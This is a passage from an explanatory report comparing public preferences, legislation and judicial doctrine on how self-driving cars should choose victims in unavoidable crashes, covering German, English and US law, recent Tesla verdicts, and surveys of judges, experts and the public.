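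A manufacturer could argue that the car does not use the pedestrian's death to save anyone, since the swerve would have worked just as well on an empty pavement. But the air force did not need the passengers' deaths either, since shooting down a plane with no passengers would have protected the people on the ground equally well. A better argument is that the constitution directly binds the state and not private companies. Even then, the Court held that the state must protect people's lives from third parties, and the state decides which cars to approve.

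Programming a car's choice in advance makes only a limited legal difference. The German Ethics Commission relied on the fact that when engineers write the software, nobody knows who the victims will be. Yet parliament did not know who would be on the plane when it passed the Aviation Security Act, and the Court still struck the power down. One difference is that a minister would have had to decide to kill a particular planeload of people, whereas nobody makes a further decision once the software is finished. The judgment is therefore strong authority against a law that tells cars to hit one bystander to save three, but weaker authority against one that tells manufacturers to reduce injuries in general, without specifying whom a car may hit.

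### German criminal law

The Constitutional Court left open whether a pilot who shot down the plane anyway would be guilty of a crime. The same question arises for a human driver who swerves onto the pavement.

Section 34 of the German Criminal Code justifies an otherwise criminal act if it averts a danger and the interest it protects substantially outweighs the one it harms. On the prevailing view, lives cannot be added up, so three lives do not outweigh one, and killing one person to save three is unlawful.

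The driver might instead appeal to a conflict of duties. Under this doctrine, a father who can rescue only one of his two drowning children acts lawfully whichever child he saves. But the doctrine covers conflicts between two duties to rescue, and the driver also has a duty not to kill the person on the pavement. The driver could reply that driving on would also have counted as killing, so he faced two conflicting duties not to kill, as Foot's trolley driver does. Scholars disagree about whether the doctrine covers that conflict.

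Even if the killing is unlawful, the driver may escape punishment. Section 35 excuses people who act to save themselves, a relative or somebody close to them. It would cover a driver who swerved to save their own children, but not one who swerved to save strangers. Some lawyers accept a further, unwritten excuse for extreme conflicts of conscience. The debate about it goes back to the post-war trials of doctors who had given up some patients to the Nazi killing programme to save others.

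These excuses exist because people in an emergency are under terrible pressure. An engineer who writes the same choice into software months earlier isn't under that pressure, so could hardly rely on them. But a prosecutor would find it harder to show that the engineer meant to kill anyone, and would more likely allege negligence. The court would then have to decide whether the software created a greater risk than the law tolerates. The law already tolerates some risk, since it lets companies sell ordinary cars although everyone knows that some of them will kill people. Complying with the German Act of 2021 would help the engineer's defence, but the Act has no rule on whether the number of potential victims should affect the car's choice.

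### English law

In *R v Dudley and Stephens* (1884), two shipwrecked sailors killed a cabin boy and ate him to stay alive. The court found them guilty of murder, holding that necessity was no defence, but the Crown commuted their death sentences to six months in prison. Lord Coleridge, who gave the judgment, asked who could measure the comparative value of lives.

English judges have made one notable exception. In *Re A* (2000), the Court of Appeal allowed surgeons to separate conjoined twins because both would soon die otherwise, although the operation was certain to kill the weaker one. Lord Justice Brooke relied on necessity, which in his view required the act to be needed to avoid an inevitable and irreparable evil, to go no further than reasonably necessary, and to do no harm out of proportion to the harm avoided. The exception does not help a driver who kills somebody on the pavement,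 because that person would otherwise have lived.

*Re A* might help in the earlier example of a mother and child who will both die if the car stays on course. The two legal systems differ here, since the German court refused to give any weight to the fact that the victims would die anyway. *Re A* is still an imperfect match, because nobody could have saved the weaker twin, whereas the car could save either the mother or the child.

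An English prosecutor might charge the driver with causing death by dangerous driving, which is a more natural charge than murder. That offence requires driving far below the standard of a competent and careful driver, and someone who had only a second to react may not have fallen that far short. The driver could also plead duress of circumstances, a defence for people who break the law to escape a threat of death or serious injury. It is not available for murder, but English courts have accepted it for driving offences. In *R v Willer* (1986), the Court of Appeal quashed the conviction of a man who had driven on the pavement to escape a gang.

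A driverless car has no driver to charge, but prosecutors could charge the company with corporate manslaughter. They would have to prove a gross failure in how it managed its activities. The company could not easily plead duress, for the same reason as the German engineer. The victim's family could receive compensation without a conviction. Under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, the insurer must generally pay when an insured car causes a crash while driving itself, so a British civil court might never have to decide whether the swerve was right.

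### American product liability

In the United States, the victim's family would probably sue the manufacturer and argue that the car's design was defective. States have their own rules, but two tests for a defective design are common. The California Court of Appeal explained both in *Harcourt v. Tesla, Inc* (2026), where a two-year-old had climbed into a new Tesla, put it into gear and driven it into his mother.

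Under the consumer-expectation test, a design is defective if it makes the product less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. Under the risk-benefit test, which other states call risk-utility, a design is defective if its dangers outweigh its benefits. Harcourt, the mother, relied only on the consumer-expectation test and lost. The court held that ordinary people have no settled idea of how such a complex system should perform in unusual circumstances like these. California courts reserve the consumer-expectation test for more familiar failures, such as a bus seat with nothing to hold on to or a car that explodes at a stoplight.

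In the pavement case, the family would argue that everybody expects cars to stay off the pavement. The manufacturer would reply that nobody has a settled expectation about what a car should do when three people will otherwise die. After *Harcourt*, the manufacturer probably has the better argument. Courts tend to reject the consumer-expectation test for unusual crashes such as dilemmas, so the test gives public opinion less of a way into the law than it might seem to. Even where the test applies, it concerns what people assume a product will do, which a survey of their preferences does not measure.

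The risk-benefit test suits the case better. In California, once the family has shown that the design caused the death, the manufacturer must prove that the design's benefits outweigh its dangers. The court can consider how serious and how likely the danger was, whether a safer design was feasible, what it would have cost and what new problems it would have caused. But in Florida, the family must show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk, according to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida in *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2025).

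The result depends on which alternative the court considers. Suppose, with invented figures, that a fleet meets this emergency ten times.

| Design | Emergencies | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Swerve onto the pavement | 10 | 10 |
| Brake and stay on course | 10 | 30 |
| Slow down before blind bends, and swerve if necessary | 2 | 2 |

The manufacturer would compare its design with staying on course and point to the 20 lives saved. The family's lawyer would instead compare it with the design that slows down, which would have saved eight more. The trial would then be about why the car was going so fast, and the jury might never have to decide whether one person should die to save three. If the car had stayed on course, the families of the three victims could also have sued, citing the swerve as the safer alternative.

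Advance programming is central to this test because the jury judges the car's design rather than a split-second reaction. This is also the only one of these tests in which saving three people by sacrificing one clearly counts in the defendant's favour.

| Legal test | What the court decides | Likely view of the swerve | Effect of programming in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| German constitutional law | Whether parliament may require it | It may not | Small, unless the law only requires fewer injuries in general |
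| German criminal law | Whether somebody committed a crime | Unlawful for a human driver, but perhaps excused | The excuses fall away and negligence becomes the issue |
| English criminal law | Whether somebody committed a crime | No defence to murder, but perhaps one to a driving offence | The company's management becomes the issue |
| US consumer expectations | Whether the car was less safe than people expect | The test probably does not apply | Little |
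| US risk-benefit | Whether the design's benefits outweigh its dangers | Defensible if no safer design was feasible | The design is what the jury judges |

Some of these answers differ because the courts are deciding different questions. A country could consistently forbid its parliament to order the swerve and also spare a manufacturer from paying damages for it. The courts do disagree about whether the number of lives saved can justify killing someone who was safe. German courts hold that it cannot, as do English courts outside the narrow exception in *Re A*, while American product law does not rule it out.

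### How lay judgement enters through juries

In American injury cases, jurors can decide whether a design was defective, how to divide the fault and how much the defendant must pay. Ordinary people have no such say in most other countries. England uses juries for serious crimes but hardly ever for injury claims. In German murder trials, two lay judges sit with three professional ones.

A jury is still very different from a survey sample. Jurors hear evidence about one victim, often for weeks, and the judge tells them which legal test to apply. The judge can also end the case before they decide it, as the trial judge did after Harcourt had presented her evidence. Jurors usually give no reasons, so a verdict against a manufacturer would not show whether they objected to the swerve or the speed.

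Juries will also see an unrepresentative selection of victims. Cowan (2026) explains in *Get way more money on your Waymo cases*, a guide for claimants' lawyers, that Waymo's account holders agree to take injury claims to arbitration. A pedestrian or cyclist without an account can go to court. If a robotaxi sacrificed its passenger to save three pedestrians, an arbitrator might well hear the resulting claim, but if it killed a pedestrian instead, a jury could hear it. Over time, verdicts could push companies towards protecting people outside the car, simply because juries hear more of their cases.

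### Verdicts and settlements in 2025 and 2026

The best-known recent verdict concerns driver assistance, which a human must supervise. In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car ran through a junction at about 62 mph and hit a parked Chevrolet, which struck two pedestrians. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and seriously injured Dillon Angulo.

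In August 2025, a jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%, according to Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025). It ordered Tesla to pay more than $42 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages. The claimants had argued that Tesla let drivers use Autopilot on roads it was not designed for and did too little to keep them attentive. The trial judge upheld the verdict in February 2026 (Insurance Journal, 2026). Tesla appealed, and the case was still pending in July, when the U.S. Chamber of Commerce urged the appeals court to overturn the verdict. The Chamber objected, among other things, to making manufacturers adopt safety features that are not standard in the industry.

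Juries have not always found against Tesla. In 2023, a California jury cleared Autopilot in the first trial over a death blamed on it (Fortune, 2023). Other cases end in settlements, which compensate families but produce no ruling that later courts could follow. In 2026, Tesla settled a suit over a fatal 2023 crash involving its Full Self-Driving system (Claims Journal, 2026). It also settled one over a fatal Autopilot crash into a parked fire truck (Lambert, 2026).

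Some legislators think juries have too much power over these cases. A Florida bill would have limited the liability of companies that make advanced driving systems and allowed punitive damages only in narrow circumstances. It died in committee in March 2026, according to Electrek, but its sponsor can introduce it again.

There seems to be no reported jury verdict involving a car with no human driver. Changing Lanes' *Robotaxi Companies Must Always Pay*, a commentary on the Tesla verdict, notes that Waymo has never lost a similar case and attributes this to Waymo's acceptance of liability for how its system drives. A company that accepts liability has less reason to fight a trial over fault, so it may be a long time before a court first rules on a real dilemma.

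None of these cases was about a choice between victims. In the Key Largo case, stopping in time would have kept everyone safe, and the claimants alleged that the car had detected the obstacles but neither warned McGee nor braked.

### What is known about judges' own views

No published survey appears to have put the same dilemmas to judges or legislators and to the public. The closest study of judges, Rachlinski and Wistrich's *Judging Autonomous Vehicles* (2022), tested how they assign blame. It gave short cases to 967 judges, most of them American trial judges, at judicial training events. A taxi hits a pedestrian because glare from a mirrored building has fooled either the human driver or the self-driving car's sensors. Judges who read the self-driving version also read that such cars have about as many accidents as human drivers.

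In the first experiment, the pedestrian was jaywalking and glancing at a phone. Judges assigned an average of 52% of the fault to the self-driving taxi and 43% to the human-driven one. That difference could decide a real case, because a pedestrian who is more than half to blame receives nothing in the states concerned. The pedestrian would have received some compensation under 67% of the judges' decisions in the self-driving version and 51% in the human-driven version.

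In the second experiment, the taxi company had already admitted full liability, and the judges only had to set damages for pain and suffering. The average award was $330,000 when the taxi drove itself and $256,000 when a human drove, although the injuries were identical. A few very large awards affected these averages, and the median was $100,000 in both versions. But judges were about half as likely to award nothing in the self-driving version (6% against 13%).

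Rachlinski and Wistrich see both results as bias. They acknowledge that the first may be defensible, because a failure by a team of engineers may be more blameworthy than a driver's moment of inattention. The second is harder to defend, since compensation should depend on the injury.

A manufacturer cannot assume that a court will treat it leniently because its car made the choice most people favor. In one of the lay studies that Rachlinski and Wistrich review, people thought it right to kill one person to save five, whether a human or a car made the decision. Related work by some of the same researchers found that people held the automated system more responsible for the choice than a human. Nobody has tested whether judges react the same way.

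For now, researchers can only infer judges' views on dilemmas from doctrine and rulings, which are an imperfect guide. A German judge might privately think the car should swerve and still rule that parliament may not require it. A useful survey would give judges, legislators and the public the same crash scenario and ask each group what the car should do and what the law requires.

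## Comparing the three positions

Public preferences, legislation and judicial doctrine conflict less often than the debate about self-driving cars suggests. In the table below, "agreement" and "conflict" describe how a law or doctrine relates to the public preference in the same row, and the brackets give the strength of the evidence. Evidence of a public preference is strong if the preference appears in differently worded surveys. Evidence about legislation is strong if a binding text clearly covers the point. Entries for judges are moderate at best, because each is an inference from other kinds of case. "Silence" means there is no rule to rate.

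| Feature | Public preference | Legislation | Judicial doctrine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans or animals | Save humans (strong) | Agreement (strong) | Agreement (moderate) |
| Number of lives | Save the larger group (strong if nobody is at fault) | Silence in the German Act and the EU regulation; conflict under UN Regulation 157 if the car would have to swerve into somebody (strong, but only for motorway-type roads) | Conflict in Germany and England if the car would have to hit somebody who was safe (moderate); possible agreement in US product liability (weak) |
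| Age | Save the young (moderate) | Conflict (strong) | Conflict in Germany (moderate) |
| Gender | Ignore it (strong) | Agreement (strong) | Agreement in Germany (weak) |
| Social status | Ignore it (strong) | Agreement (moderate) | Agreement in Germany (weak) |
| Obedience to traffic law | Save lawful pedestrians (moderate) | Silence | Silence |
| Passengers or pedestrians | Save pedestrians (weak) | Agreement in the EU, which forbids putting passengers first (moderate); silence in the German Act | Silence |
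| Swerving or staying on course | Stay on course (weak) | Agreement under UN Regulation 157 if somebody is in the way (moderate); otherwise silence | Agreement in Germany and England if somebody is in the way (moderate) |

The legislation column covers only Germany, the EU and UN Regulation 157. The entry for social status is only moderate because the German and EU texts forbid weighting by "personal characteristics" but do not mention status.

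The positions clearly conflict over only two features, age and the number of lives. They conflict over the number of lives when the car can spare a larger group only by hitting someone who would otherwise be safe.

Obedience to traffic law could become a third point of disagreement. Awad and colleagues expect that a rule favouring law-abiding pedestrians over jaywalkers would be popular in the Netherlands and Singapore but might anger people in the United States, Sweden and Britain, where the preference is weaker.

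### Virtual reality choices and the German rules

*Autonomous Vehicles Require Socio-Political Acceptance* (Bergmann, Schlicht and colleagues, 2018) directly compared people's choices with the official rules in the German Ethics Commission's report. The researchers put 189 participants in Germany into a virtual car travelling at 36 km/h. When people appeared ahead, participants had four seconds to change lanes or stay where they were. The screen went black just before the collision.

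| Choice | Result | The Commission's position |
|---|---|---|
| Hit one person or a group | 95% hit the one person | Reducing injuries in general may be justifiable |
| Hit a child or an elderly person | 91% saved the child | Age must not count |
| Hit a group in the road or one person on the pavement | About 90% drove onto the pavement | No sacrifice of uninvolved people |
| Hit a group or drive towards a chasm | 52% chose the chasm to save two people, and about 70% to save five or more | The state must not require self-sacrifice |

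Bergmann and colleagues find agreement only in the first row. They want society to discuss the issues in the other three, and think officials should reconsider the rules if the discussion does not change people's minds.

All but 2.6% of participants drove onto the pavement at least once, but nothing in the scene explained why people were standing in the road. The researchers suggest testing cases in which those people were clearly careless, since it seems unfair for somebody on the pavement to die because of another person's inattention.

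The participants were also young, with an average age of 24, and two thirds were men. They were driving the car themselves, so the results are weaker evidence of the rule they would want every car to follow.

### Social status: a fault in the survey

The Moral Machine's users favoured high-status characters, such as executives, over homeless people, a preference the German Act forbids cars to follow. But when a survey lets people say that status should not count, most do, so the Moral Machine's results alone don't show that the public disagrees with the Act about status.

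This conflict disappears when the survey includes the right answer options, so the solution is a better survey. A legislator who compromised, perhaps by giving status a small weight, would be responding to a demand few people make.

### Age: a conflict of values

Public preferences and official judgements on age are closer in better surveys, but they still differ. Many people favour the young even when they can choose an impartial option, while German and EU law forbid cars to favour the young.

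Bergmann and colleagues describe two ideas of equality that lead to different answers. Egalitarian treatment means treating people the same way whatever their age. Egalitarian consideration means giving everyone's well-being equal weight, which can favour a child because a child has more years of life to lose. A person can understand both ideas and still prefer either.

Bergmann and colleagues add that the German constitution does not list age among the forbidden grounds of discrimination, so the Commission went beyond that list when it banned distinctions by age. However, the Federal Constitutional Court's ruling on hijacked planes supports the ban, because the Court held that a life has the same protection no matter how little of it is left.

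Their experiment also suggests that some of the sympathy for children may come from how easily they get hurt. When one of two adults was kneeling, and so more exposed to a head injury, 62% of participants saved the kneeling one. Participants also saved a child less often over a kneeling adult (79%) than over a standing one (90%).

A larger sample would measure this disagreement more precisely but would not settle it. To settle it, someone has to argue for one idea of equality over the other, and a body with the authority to do so has to choose between them.

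### One crash or every crash: different questions

About 90% of Bergmann and colleagues' participants drove onto the pavement to save a larger group, yet a German court would probably strike down a law that required cars to do so. The participants were deciding what to do in one crash, while the court would be deciding whether the state may order the sacrifice of people who are safe, in every future crash of that kind. A person could therefore swerve in the crash and oppose the law without contradiction. The Ethics Commission drew a similar distinction between judging one driver after a crash and programming every car in advance.

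A general rule also has to work when the facts are uncertain. Suppose the car's software detects two people in the road and one on the pavement, and that swerving will certainly kill the person on the pavement. If the car brakes and stays on course, it kills both people in the road with probability *p*. Otherwise they jump clear, or the sensors were wrong and nobody was there. Staying on course then kills 2*p* people on average and swerving kills one, so swerving saves lives on average only if *p* is more than one half. A survey that specifies who will die sets *p* at 1, but in real traffic it will often be much lower.

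The conflict over self-sacrifice has a similar cause. Many participants were willing to drive towards the chasm themselves, while the Commission held that the state must not force anybody to do that. Someone who would volunteer to do it can still agree with the Commission.

The philosopher Himmelreich sees this as a general problem with trolley cases, which focus on one person's choice, whereas society has to choose collectively and its members disagree about values. He concludes that society needs a compromise. In *Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles* (2020), Keeling accepts that a rule for cars needs broad acceptance, but questions why a rule based on moral principles could not get it. A survey could test this by asking people whether they would accept a particular rule for every car, including when they are pedestrians. Researchers could then put the same question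 to judges and legislators.

### Official silence mistaken for disagreement

France's National Pilot Committee for Digital Ethics (2021) made 19 recommendations in *Ethical Issues Regarding "Autonomous Vehicles"*. It discussed dilemmas but made no specific recommendation about them. France belongs to the group of countries whose Moral Machine users had a particularly strong preference for sparing the young, and the committee neither endorsed nor rejected that preference.

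It did recommend consulting the public before local authorities allow the vehicles. For public transport, the consultation would cover service quality, the environment and jobs, but the recommendation does not mention who should bear the risk in a crash. It also recommended allowing only standardised, certified driving modes, which would leave owners little room to choose their own ethical settings.

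The German Act contains no rule on whether cars should consider the number of lives at risk, but this does not show that parliament wanted them to save the larger group. Its members may have disagreed, expected the courts to decide or never considered the question. It would be sensible to ask the responsible body for a position. If it prefers to leave the matter open, it should say so and explain why.

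### What the experts think

The people who build and approve the cars have much influence while officials are silent. For *All things equal*, Milford, Malgir and colleagues (2025) interviewed 46 experts, just over half for a Swiss group and the rest for an international one. Thirty-three had worked directly on developing self-driving cars, ten worked in related fields such as traffic management, and three worked for regulators.

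The interviewers described two crashes. In the first, a car rounds a blind bend and must hit one of two pedestrians. In the second, a boulder falls in front of the car. The car's occupant will die unless it swerves onto the pavement, where it would kill a pedestrian. The interviewers then changed the facts, for example by adding people or by putting a pedestrian on the wrong side of the road, to see what would change the expert's mind.

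| Consideration | Experts who relied on it |
|---|---|
| Number of lives | 17 |
| Traffic rules | 10 |
| Who was responsible or had accepted the risk | 10 |
| The victims' character or value to society | 5 |
| Protecting the car's occupant | 3 |

These figures are not votes, because an expert could mention several considerations and the follow-up questions differed between interviews. Thirteen experts kept their original answers in both crashes, eight changed both answers, another eight changed one, eleven wavered and six avoided the question.

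Eight experts refused to sacrifice the pedestrian in the second crash however the interviewers changed the facts, even when they put more people in the car. They reasoned that the occupants had accepted the risk of travelling and the pedestrian had not. This is close to the German Commission's protection of uninvolved people, but far from what most participants did in virtual reality. Some of those who would save the larger group gave a practical reason that rarely comes up in philosophy, which is that a group's movements are harder to predict, so it is safer to steer away from it.

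The five who mentioned character are a small but worrying minority. One of them wanted to know how valuable each person was to society. German and EU law seem meant to exclude that kind of judgement, and most of the public reject the similar idea of ranking people by social status.

Milford and colleagues say that the experts who favoured saving more lives directly oppose the German guidelines. This overstates the disagreement, because the Commission objected to sacrificing a particular person but not to reducing injuries in general.

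In *'That's just weird'*, Milford, Elger and Shaw (2025) used the same interviews to ask whether it matters that a car, rather than a human driver, decides to kill. Sixteen experts said that the decision really comes from outside the car, mostly from its designers. Some thought a car would decide better than a driver acting on reflex, while others worried that it lacked empathy or intuition. A few disliked the idea of every car doing the same thing, because they valued the variety of human reactions. This objection is awkward for a regulator, because a common rule is meant to make cars behave consistently.

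### Whether experts agree more than citizens

In *Morality on the road*, Pflanzer, Cecchini and colleagues (2025) surveyed 274 people with at least a master's degree in philosophy and found that they did not disagree along the lines of their theories. In one of the study's two stories, a caring or abusive parent is driving a child to school when the traffic light turns yellow. The parent either stops or speeds up, and the child either arrives on time or misses school after a minor collision. The philosophers rated the driver's action on a ten-point scale.

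The driver's character, obedience to traffic rules and the outcome all affected the ratings. Obeying the rules mattered most, raising the average rating by 2.7 points. A questionnaire sorted the philosophers by whether they cared most about character, duties or consequences, but the groups did not differ significantly in how they weighed the three factors.

Pflanzer and colleagues see this as a promising basis for widely accepted guidelines. It does not yet provide a rule for dilemmas, because the drivers were human, no lives were at stake and nobody had to choose between victims. Only 37 of the philosophers were in the group that cared most about duties, so the study could easily have missed a modest difference. The second story, about taking a cat to the vet, also produced no clear results when the researchers analysed it separately.

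A larger study found that ethicists' judgements can depend on whether they read about a case or watch it on video. Cecchini, Pflanzer and colleagues (2026), in *Goodness behind a wheel*, gave 457 ethicists slightly adapted versions of the same stories. About half read them, and the others watched video clips.

| Average rating by ethicists (1 to 10) | Driver obeyed the rule | Driver broke the rule |
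|---|---|---|
| Written story | 3.8 | 5.2 |
| Video | 4.9 | 3.3 |

The ethicists who read the stories preferred the rule-breakers, while the philosophers, given nearly the same text, had shown the opposite preference. The researchers have no firm explanation. Whatever the cause, anyone who checks public surveys for the effects of wording and presentation should check expert opinion for them too.

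The ethicists' preferred theories again made no significant difference. The same was true overall of 146 students without formal training in moral philosophy, who watched similar scenes on a 360-degree screen. So the agreement across theories doesn't seem to come from expertise. But individuals who prefer the same theory can still differ widely.

None of this shows that experts agree among themselves more than citizens do. In virtual reality, 95% of the choices ordinary people made saved the larger group, while the engineers and regulators in the interviews disagreed about which considerations should count at all. The methods are too different for a fair comparison, since an interviewer who keeps changing the facts will bring out doubts that a four-second choice cannot. But the German Commission had months to deliberate, and its members still disagreed about saving the greater number. A government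 that leaves the question to an expert panel should expect its members to disagree too, and the panel's answer may depend on whom the government appoints.

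## Testing public preferences against ethical theories and human rights

Citizens disagree among themselves about whom a self-driving car should protect, as do experts, so a government cannot settle the question by choosing which group to ask. Several philosophers have proposed ways to use both groups' views, letting a public preference shape policy only if good ethical arguments also support it. These proposals assume that public preferences deserve some weight, which not everyone accepts.

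### Whether public preferences should count

The moral philosopher John Harris thinks they deserve none. In *The Immoral Machine* (2019), he describes the Moral Machine team's argument as having four steps:

1. Find out what the public would prefer to see happen.
2. Use the answers to claim popular support, and to persuade owners and manufacturers that the cars follow the best solutions.
3. Treat this support as a moral licence.
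4. Take the licence as permission to program cars to kill people outside in order to save the occupants.

Harris thinks every step fails and calls it "outrageous in the extreme" to let mere preference decide who lives and who dies. According to Paulo, Möck and Kirchmair, he compares the survey to deciding whether the world is flat by asking people what they would like the answer to be. In his view, a society's morality develops slowly through its history, culture and experience, and quick answers on a website that works like a computer game cannot replace it.

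The third and fourth steps misrepresent the researchers. In *Why We Should Crowdsource AI Ethics (and How to Do So Responsibly)*, published in Behavioral Scientist, they write that nobody should translate the answers directly into policy. The answers also wouldn't support killing pedestrians to protect passengers, since Moral Machine users slightly favoured pedestrians. But Harris also demands that anyone who favours one outcome give morally persuasive reasons for it, and a count of preferences doesn't provide them.

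In *Collective Reflective Equilibrium in Practice (CREP) and controversial novel technologies*, Savulescu, Gyngell and Kahane (2021) share his worry about majorities but defend a role for public opinion. The Moral Machine had no question about whether a car should save members of the respondent's own ethnic group first. Many people might have said yes, since in smaller studies of trolley dilemmas people favoured compatriots over foreigners and sometimes discriminated by race, class or disability. No level of support would justify programming a car that way. Most people once accepted the subordination of women, so even near-universal agreement can rest on prejudice.

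The strength of a preference is also a poor guide because it varies by region. Awad and colleagues identified the three strongest worldwide preferences (for humans, for more lives and for the young) as building blocks for discussing machine ethics. But in the Eastern cluster, people favoured the law-abiding more strongly than the young, and in the Southern cluster they favoured people of high status almost as strongly as the young. A regulator in the Southern cluster who relied on strength alone would have little basis for accepting the preference for the young while rejecting the one for high status.

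Ignoring public preferences also causes problems, because ethicists have no agreed theory to replace them with. In the trolley problem, utilitarians think the bystander must divert the trolley, some of their opponents think diverting it would be wrong, and a strict egalitarian would toss a coin to give all six people the same chance of survival. A government that consulted only theory could pick whichever theory suited it. Ethical theories also rely partly on intuitions about cases. If the public's intuitions are excluded, only those of a small number of philosophers will count, which Savulescu and colleagues call "the tyranny of the unusual few". Philosophers' intuitions don't seem to be better than the public's, either. Paulo, Möck and Kirchmair cite a study by Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman, who found no evidence that philosophical expertise protects people from the effects of order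 and framing.

Savulescu and colleagues go further and treat a widely shared intuition as evidence of what is right, especially if people in different cultures share it. They accept that this evidence loses its force if the intuition turns out to come from bias. This is reasonable, but agreement across cultures cannot rule out a bias that those cultures share, as the history of attitudes to women shows. Their argument from democracy is stronger. An elected parliament can legitimately pass an unpopular law, but when it is choosing between possible laws, public support for one of them is a reason to pass it, though other reasons can outweigh that support.

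Paulo, Möck and Kirchmair would also give majorities a large role, except where a majority votes against an identifiable minority. Their example is a population that is 70% elderly and votes to save the elderly rather than the young. By that standard, the Moral Machine's users were poorly placed to vote on whether to save the young over the elderly, because most of them were young.

They also answer Harris's complaint that the Moral Machine team ignored the law, which he illustrates with the cases of the shipwrecked sailors and the conjoined twins. Laws can change, and legislators may respond to what people want as long as they respect constitutional rights. A preference is not immoral just because it conflicts with current law, since otherwise nobody could criticise a law on moral grounds.

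Awad and colleagues give a more practical reason to listen to the public. Even if ethicists agreed on how cars should handle dilemmas, they argue, their work "would be useless if citizens were to disagree" with it and keep using ordinary cars. *The Moral Psychology of AI*, a chapter on public attitudes to machine ethics, calls this the "ethical opt-out". Surveys in which people declined to buy a car that might sacrifice them suggest that the danger is real. But the argument shows only that an unpopular rule has a drawback, and it gives most influence to buyers and passengers, who can refuse to use the cars, while a cyclist in the next lane cannot opt out of the risk. A government that cared only about preventing opt-outs would therefore end up favouring passengers.

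### How CREP works

Savulescu and colleagues want a procedure that lets some public preferences into policy and keeps others out for stated reasons. Collective Reflective Equilibrium in Practice (CREP) has five main steps:

1. Screen the survey data. Researchers discard answers that depend on wording, order or mood. They also check that respondents understood the question, had time to think and represent the population.
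2. Gather the ethical theories, principles and professional guidelines that bear on the question.
3. Look for coherence. The more theories and principles support a preference, the stronger its claim to shape policy.
4. Deliberate. Where possible, citizens' juries discuss the issue first, and policy-makers then work from the juries' conclusions, the survey data and the theories.
5. Recommend a policy, which then goes through the ordinary democratic process.

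The first step includes checking whether people would do what they say. In surveys, fewer than 45% of pregnant women said they would end a pregnancy after a diagnosis of Down syndrome, but more than 90% of women who receive that diagnosis do so. Savulescu and colleagues suggest measuring such gaps in a small group, for example with virtual reality, and using the result to correct a large survey. This could backfire for cars, because many of Bonnefon and colleagues' respondents approved of a car that would sacrifice its passenger but did not want to own one. Adjusting their moral judgements to match their buying preferences would bring back the self-interest that screening should remove.

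For the second step, policy-makers could choose theories by their popularity or by how well they have withstood decades of criticism from philosophers. Savulescu and colleagues prefer the second approach because popular theories can be pernicious. They still want some balance, since a policy would lose legitimacy if it came from a theory unconnected to what the public believes.

They also want ethicists to compare the cars' real decisions with the theories and treat a serious mismatch as a fault, because engineers may not be able to predict how complex software will apply a rule.

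CREP takes its name from John Rawls's method of reflective equilibrium, in which a person adjusts judgements about cases and general principles until they support each other. Suppose somebody believes that it is always right to save the most lives, and also that a surgeon must not kill a healthy person to give their organs to five patients. These beliefs conflict, so the person has to change the principle or the judgement, see what else the change affects, and adjust again. Savulescu and colleagues list the main differences:

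| | Rawls's method, as philosophers usually practise it | CREP |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | Competent judges in theory, and professional ethicists in practice | Policy-makers, ethicists, lawyers, scientific experts and members of the public |
| Judgements about cases | One person's own | The public's, from surveys and citizens' juries |
| Theories and principles | Mainly those the person already accepts | Widely shared or well-justified theories, plus guidelines and declarations |
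| Output | Justified judgements and revised principles | A justified policy |
| Repetition | Repeated adjustment | Limited |

Users of CREP compare a public preference with each ethical theory as it stands, and treat agreement as support for the preference. They don't have to revise utilitarianism if it gives an odd answer about cars. Savulescu and colleagues designed the method this way because people can accept the same policy for different reasons, without first settling which theory is true.

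### Three preferences put through the procedure

Savulescu and colleagues apply CREP to the Moral Machine's results using three theories. Utilitarians favour whatever produces the most well-being overall. Kantians hold that everyone's equal dignity forbids sacrificing some people's rights for the good of others. Contractualists, on a simplified version of Rawls's theory, favour the rule people would choose behind the veil of ignorance.

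They first screen the data. They accept that the sample was unrepresentative, but conclude that the data probably reflect real and stable views, because respondents' backgrounds hardly affected the results and people who relied on written descriptions gave much the same answers as people who relied on the pictures. Their check does not cover the effect of forcing respondents to choose, which later surveys showed to be small for preferences about the number of lives but large for preferences about age.

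**Saving the greater number.** Utilitarians would save the larger group because more well-being survives with it. Contractualists would also save it, because people who don't know which group they will be in have a better chance of surviving under that rule. If one person is in danger on one side and five on the other, their chance is five in six, compared with one in two if the car tosses a coin. The Kantian position is less clear. The philosopher John Taurek imagined a rescuer who can reach a lifeboat with one person in it or a lifeboat with five, but not both, and argued for tossing a coin so that everybody has the same chance. Savulescu and colleagues treat this as what strict equality requires, but reply that hardly anyone accepts it. In a survey about scarce intensive care, 107 of 109 people chose to save five lives over one, and the other two wanted to toss a coin. Since two theories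 and most of the public support saving the greater number, that preference has a strong claim to shape policy.

This verdict is safest when everybody is already in danger, as in the lifeboats. A car that swerves onto a pavement to save the larger group kills somebody who was safe, whereas Taurek's rescuer only fails to reach somebody. Foot thought that difference could be decisive, and so did the German constitutional court. Yet counting theories gives the same result in both cases. Utilitarians and contractualists would still favour the swerve, as did most people in Bergmann and colleagues' virtual reality experiment. A Kantian who would happily save the five in the lifeboat could object strongly to the swerve, but under CREP this would count as only one theory against it. Policy-makers should therefore test the two cases as separate preferences and consider how serious each objection is,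 as well as how many theories support it.

**Saving women over men.** This preference conflicts with all three theories. Kantians reject any distinction by sex, and contractualists would want an equal chance whichever sex they turned out to be. Utilitarians reject it because sex makes no reliable difference to how much well-being a person has ahead of them. Their rejection depends on ignoring small differences, because women live slightly longer than men on average and a utilitarian who counted every expected year would have a small reason to save them. But the preference is weak in the Moral Machine and almost disappears when a survey lets people ignore gender, so policy-makers can discard it with confidence.

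**Saving the young over the old.** Utilitarians favour the young, who usually have more life ahead of them. Contractualists probably would too, because somebody who might be either person has more to lose by dying as the younger one. Kantians reject distinctions by age, and Savulescu and colleagues cite the German Ethics Commission's ban on them as an example of the Kantian approach. In the survey about intensive care, people usually chose the patient who would live much longer, but they tended to prefer a coin toss when the difference was as small as 40 years against 41. Savulescu and colleagues suggest a similar compromise for cars, which might save a 10-year-old over an 80-year-old but choose at random between a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old. They leave the matter to further deliberation and research.

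| Preference | Utilitarians | Kantians | Contractualists | Verdict |
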